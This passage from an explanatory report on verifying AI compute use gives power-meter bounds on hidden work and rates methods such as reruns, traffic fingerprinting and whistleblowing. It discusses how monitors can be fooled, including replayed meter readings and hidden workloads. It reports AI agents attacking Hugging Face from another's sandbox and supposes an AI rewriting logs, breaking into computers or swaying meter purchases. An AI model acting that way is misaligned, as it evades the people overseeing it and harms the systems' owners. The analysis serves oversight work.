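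The worst case for the verifier is when the declared work uses 42% of the machine. The energy limit on covert work is then 2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. At 90% use, the energy limit rises to about 2.19 but the time limit falls to 0.20, so far less covert work would fit. At 10% use, energy limits covert work to about 0.47.

In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work exceeding what the machine could do if it spent the whole period on declared-format operations. This is an upper bound that a real prover might not be able to reach. When the researchers tried to hide work from the meter, they managed 0.41 at about 22% use, where the bound was 0.72. Even 0.41 is a lot for a method meant to account for a machine's work.

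The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. The meter therefore has to belong to the verifier and be physically secure. A meter connected to the site's own control system could repeat old readings, as happened at Natanz. If the declared work didn't run, the prover could use the time and energy set aside for it for something else. Reruns help to check this, but a correct result doesn't by itself show when or where the prover computed it.

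More information about the site makes the bound tighter. Each row in the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows | Bound β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| The covert work costs at least as much per operation as two realistic workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
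| The machine was in use throughout, so its overhead can't have been as low as when cold | 0.059 |

The second row assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the prover's and that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage. Nobody can yet measure the clock speed reliably without trusting the prover. Without that measurement, the bound stays at about 1, so rerunning the work hardly helps. The third row depends on what the covert work is, which the verifier cannot observe.

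The measurements came from one type of chip in a cooperative laboratory, and were read from the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. The researchers don't extend the bound to a whole data centre. If the best figure, 0.059, did apply to a site with 100,000 chips, it would still equal the full-time work of 5,900 chips.

### Undeclared sites and small workloads

A verifier can put a gateway or a power meter only on a site it knows about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, which would rely largely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, with help from satellite images and public information. States might spread their chips over many places to make them harder to find.

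An AI might not need a hidden data centre, because it could rent or break into computers elsewhere. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face from someone else's sandbox. A gateway at OpenAI could have fingerprinted the traffic to that sandbox, but not what the agents ran there.

Smaller workloads are also harder to detect. Baker and colleagues consider work that would keep thousands of advanced chips busy for months. An AI could rewrite a log or plan a break-in with far less computing, and the extra power used would fall within a power meter's margin of error. Network taps and security features in the chips might detect smaller workloads, because they could give the verifier much more detail.

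Even if the prover declares which model it ran and a rerun matches, the verifier still has to decide whether the model or its outputs were harmful.

The methods are at very different stages.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reruns of finished models | Working software, tested on several types of chip | Computers for the reruns that both sides trust |
| Exact reruns of training | A published language model | Speeds close to those of ordinary training |
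| Proof-of-training-data | Experiments with small language models | Proof of security, and a way to keep data and weights confidential |
| Traffic fingerprinting | A design and a slow simulation | A physical device and attempts to break it |
| Power accounting | A bound and measurements on single chips | An outside meter, clock-speed readings and a bound for whole sites |
| FlexHEGs | Design proposals | Secure devices and reliable ways to analyse what they record |
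| Whistleblowing and interviews | Experience from other fields | Evidence of how well they work for AI |

In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that provers could probably get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until research had made substantial progress. They considered whistleblower programmes the option most ready for use, because these need no new technology.

If an AI might take over a site, the verifier would do better to install its own equipment before the AI manages purchasing and maintenance, and to send its own people to inspect the equipment afterwards. An AI that already manages purchasing and maintenance could influence which meter the site buys or where a technician connects it.
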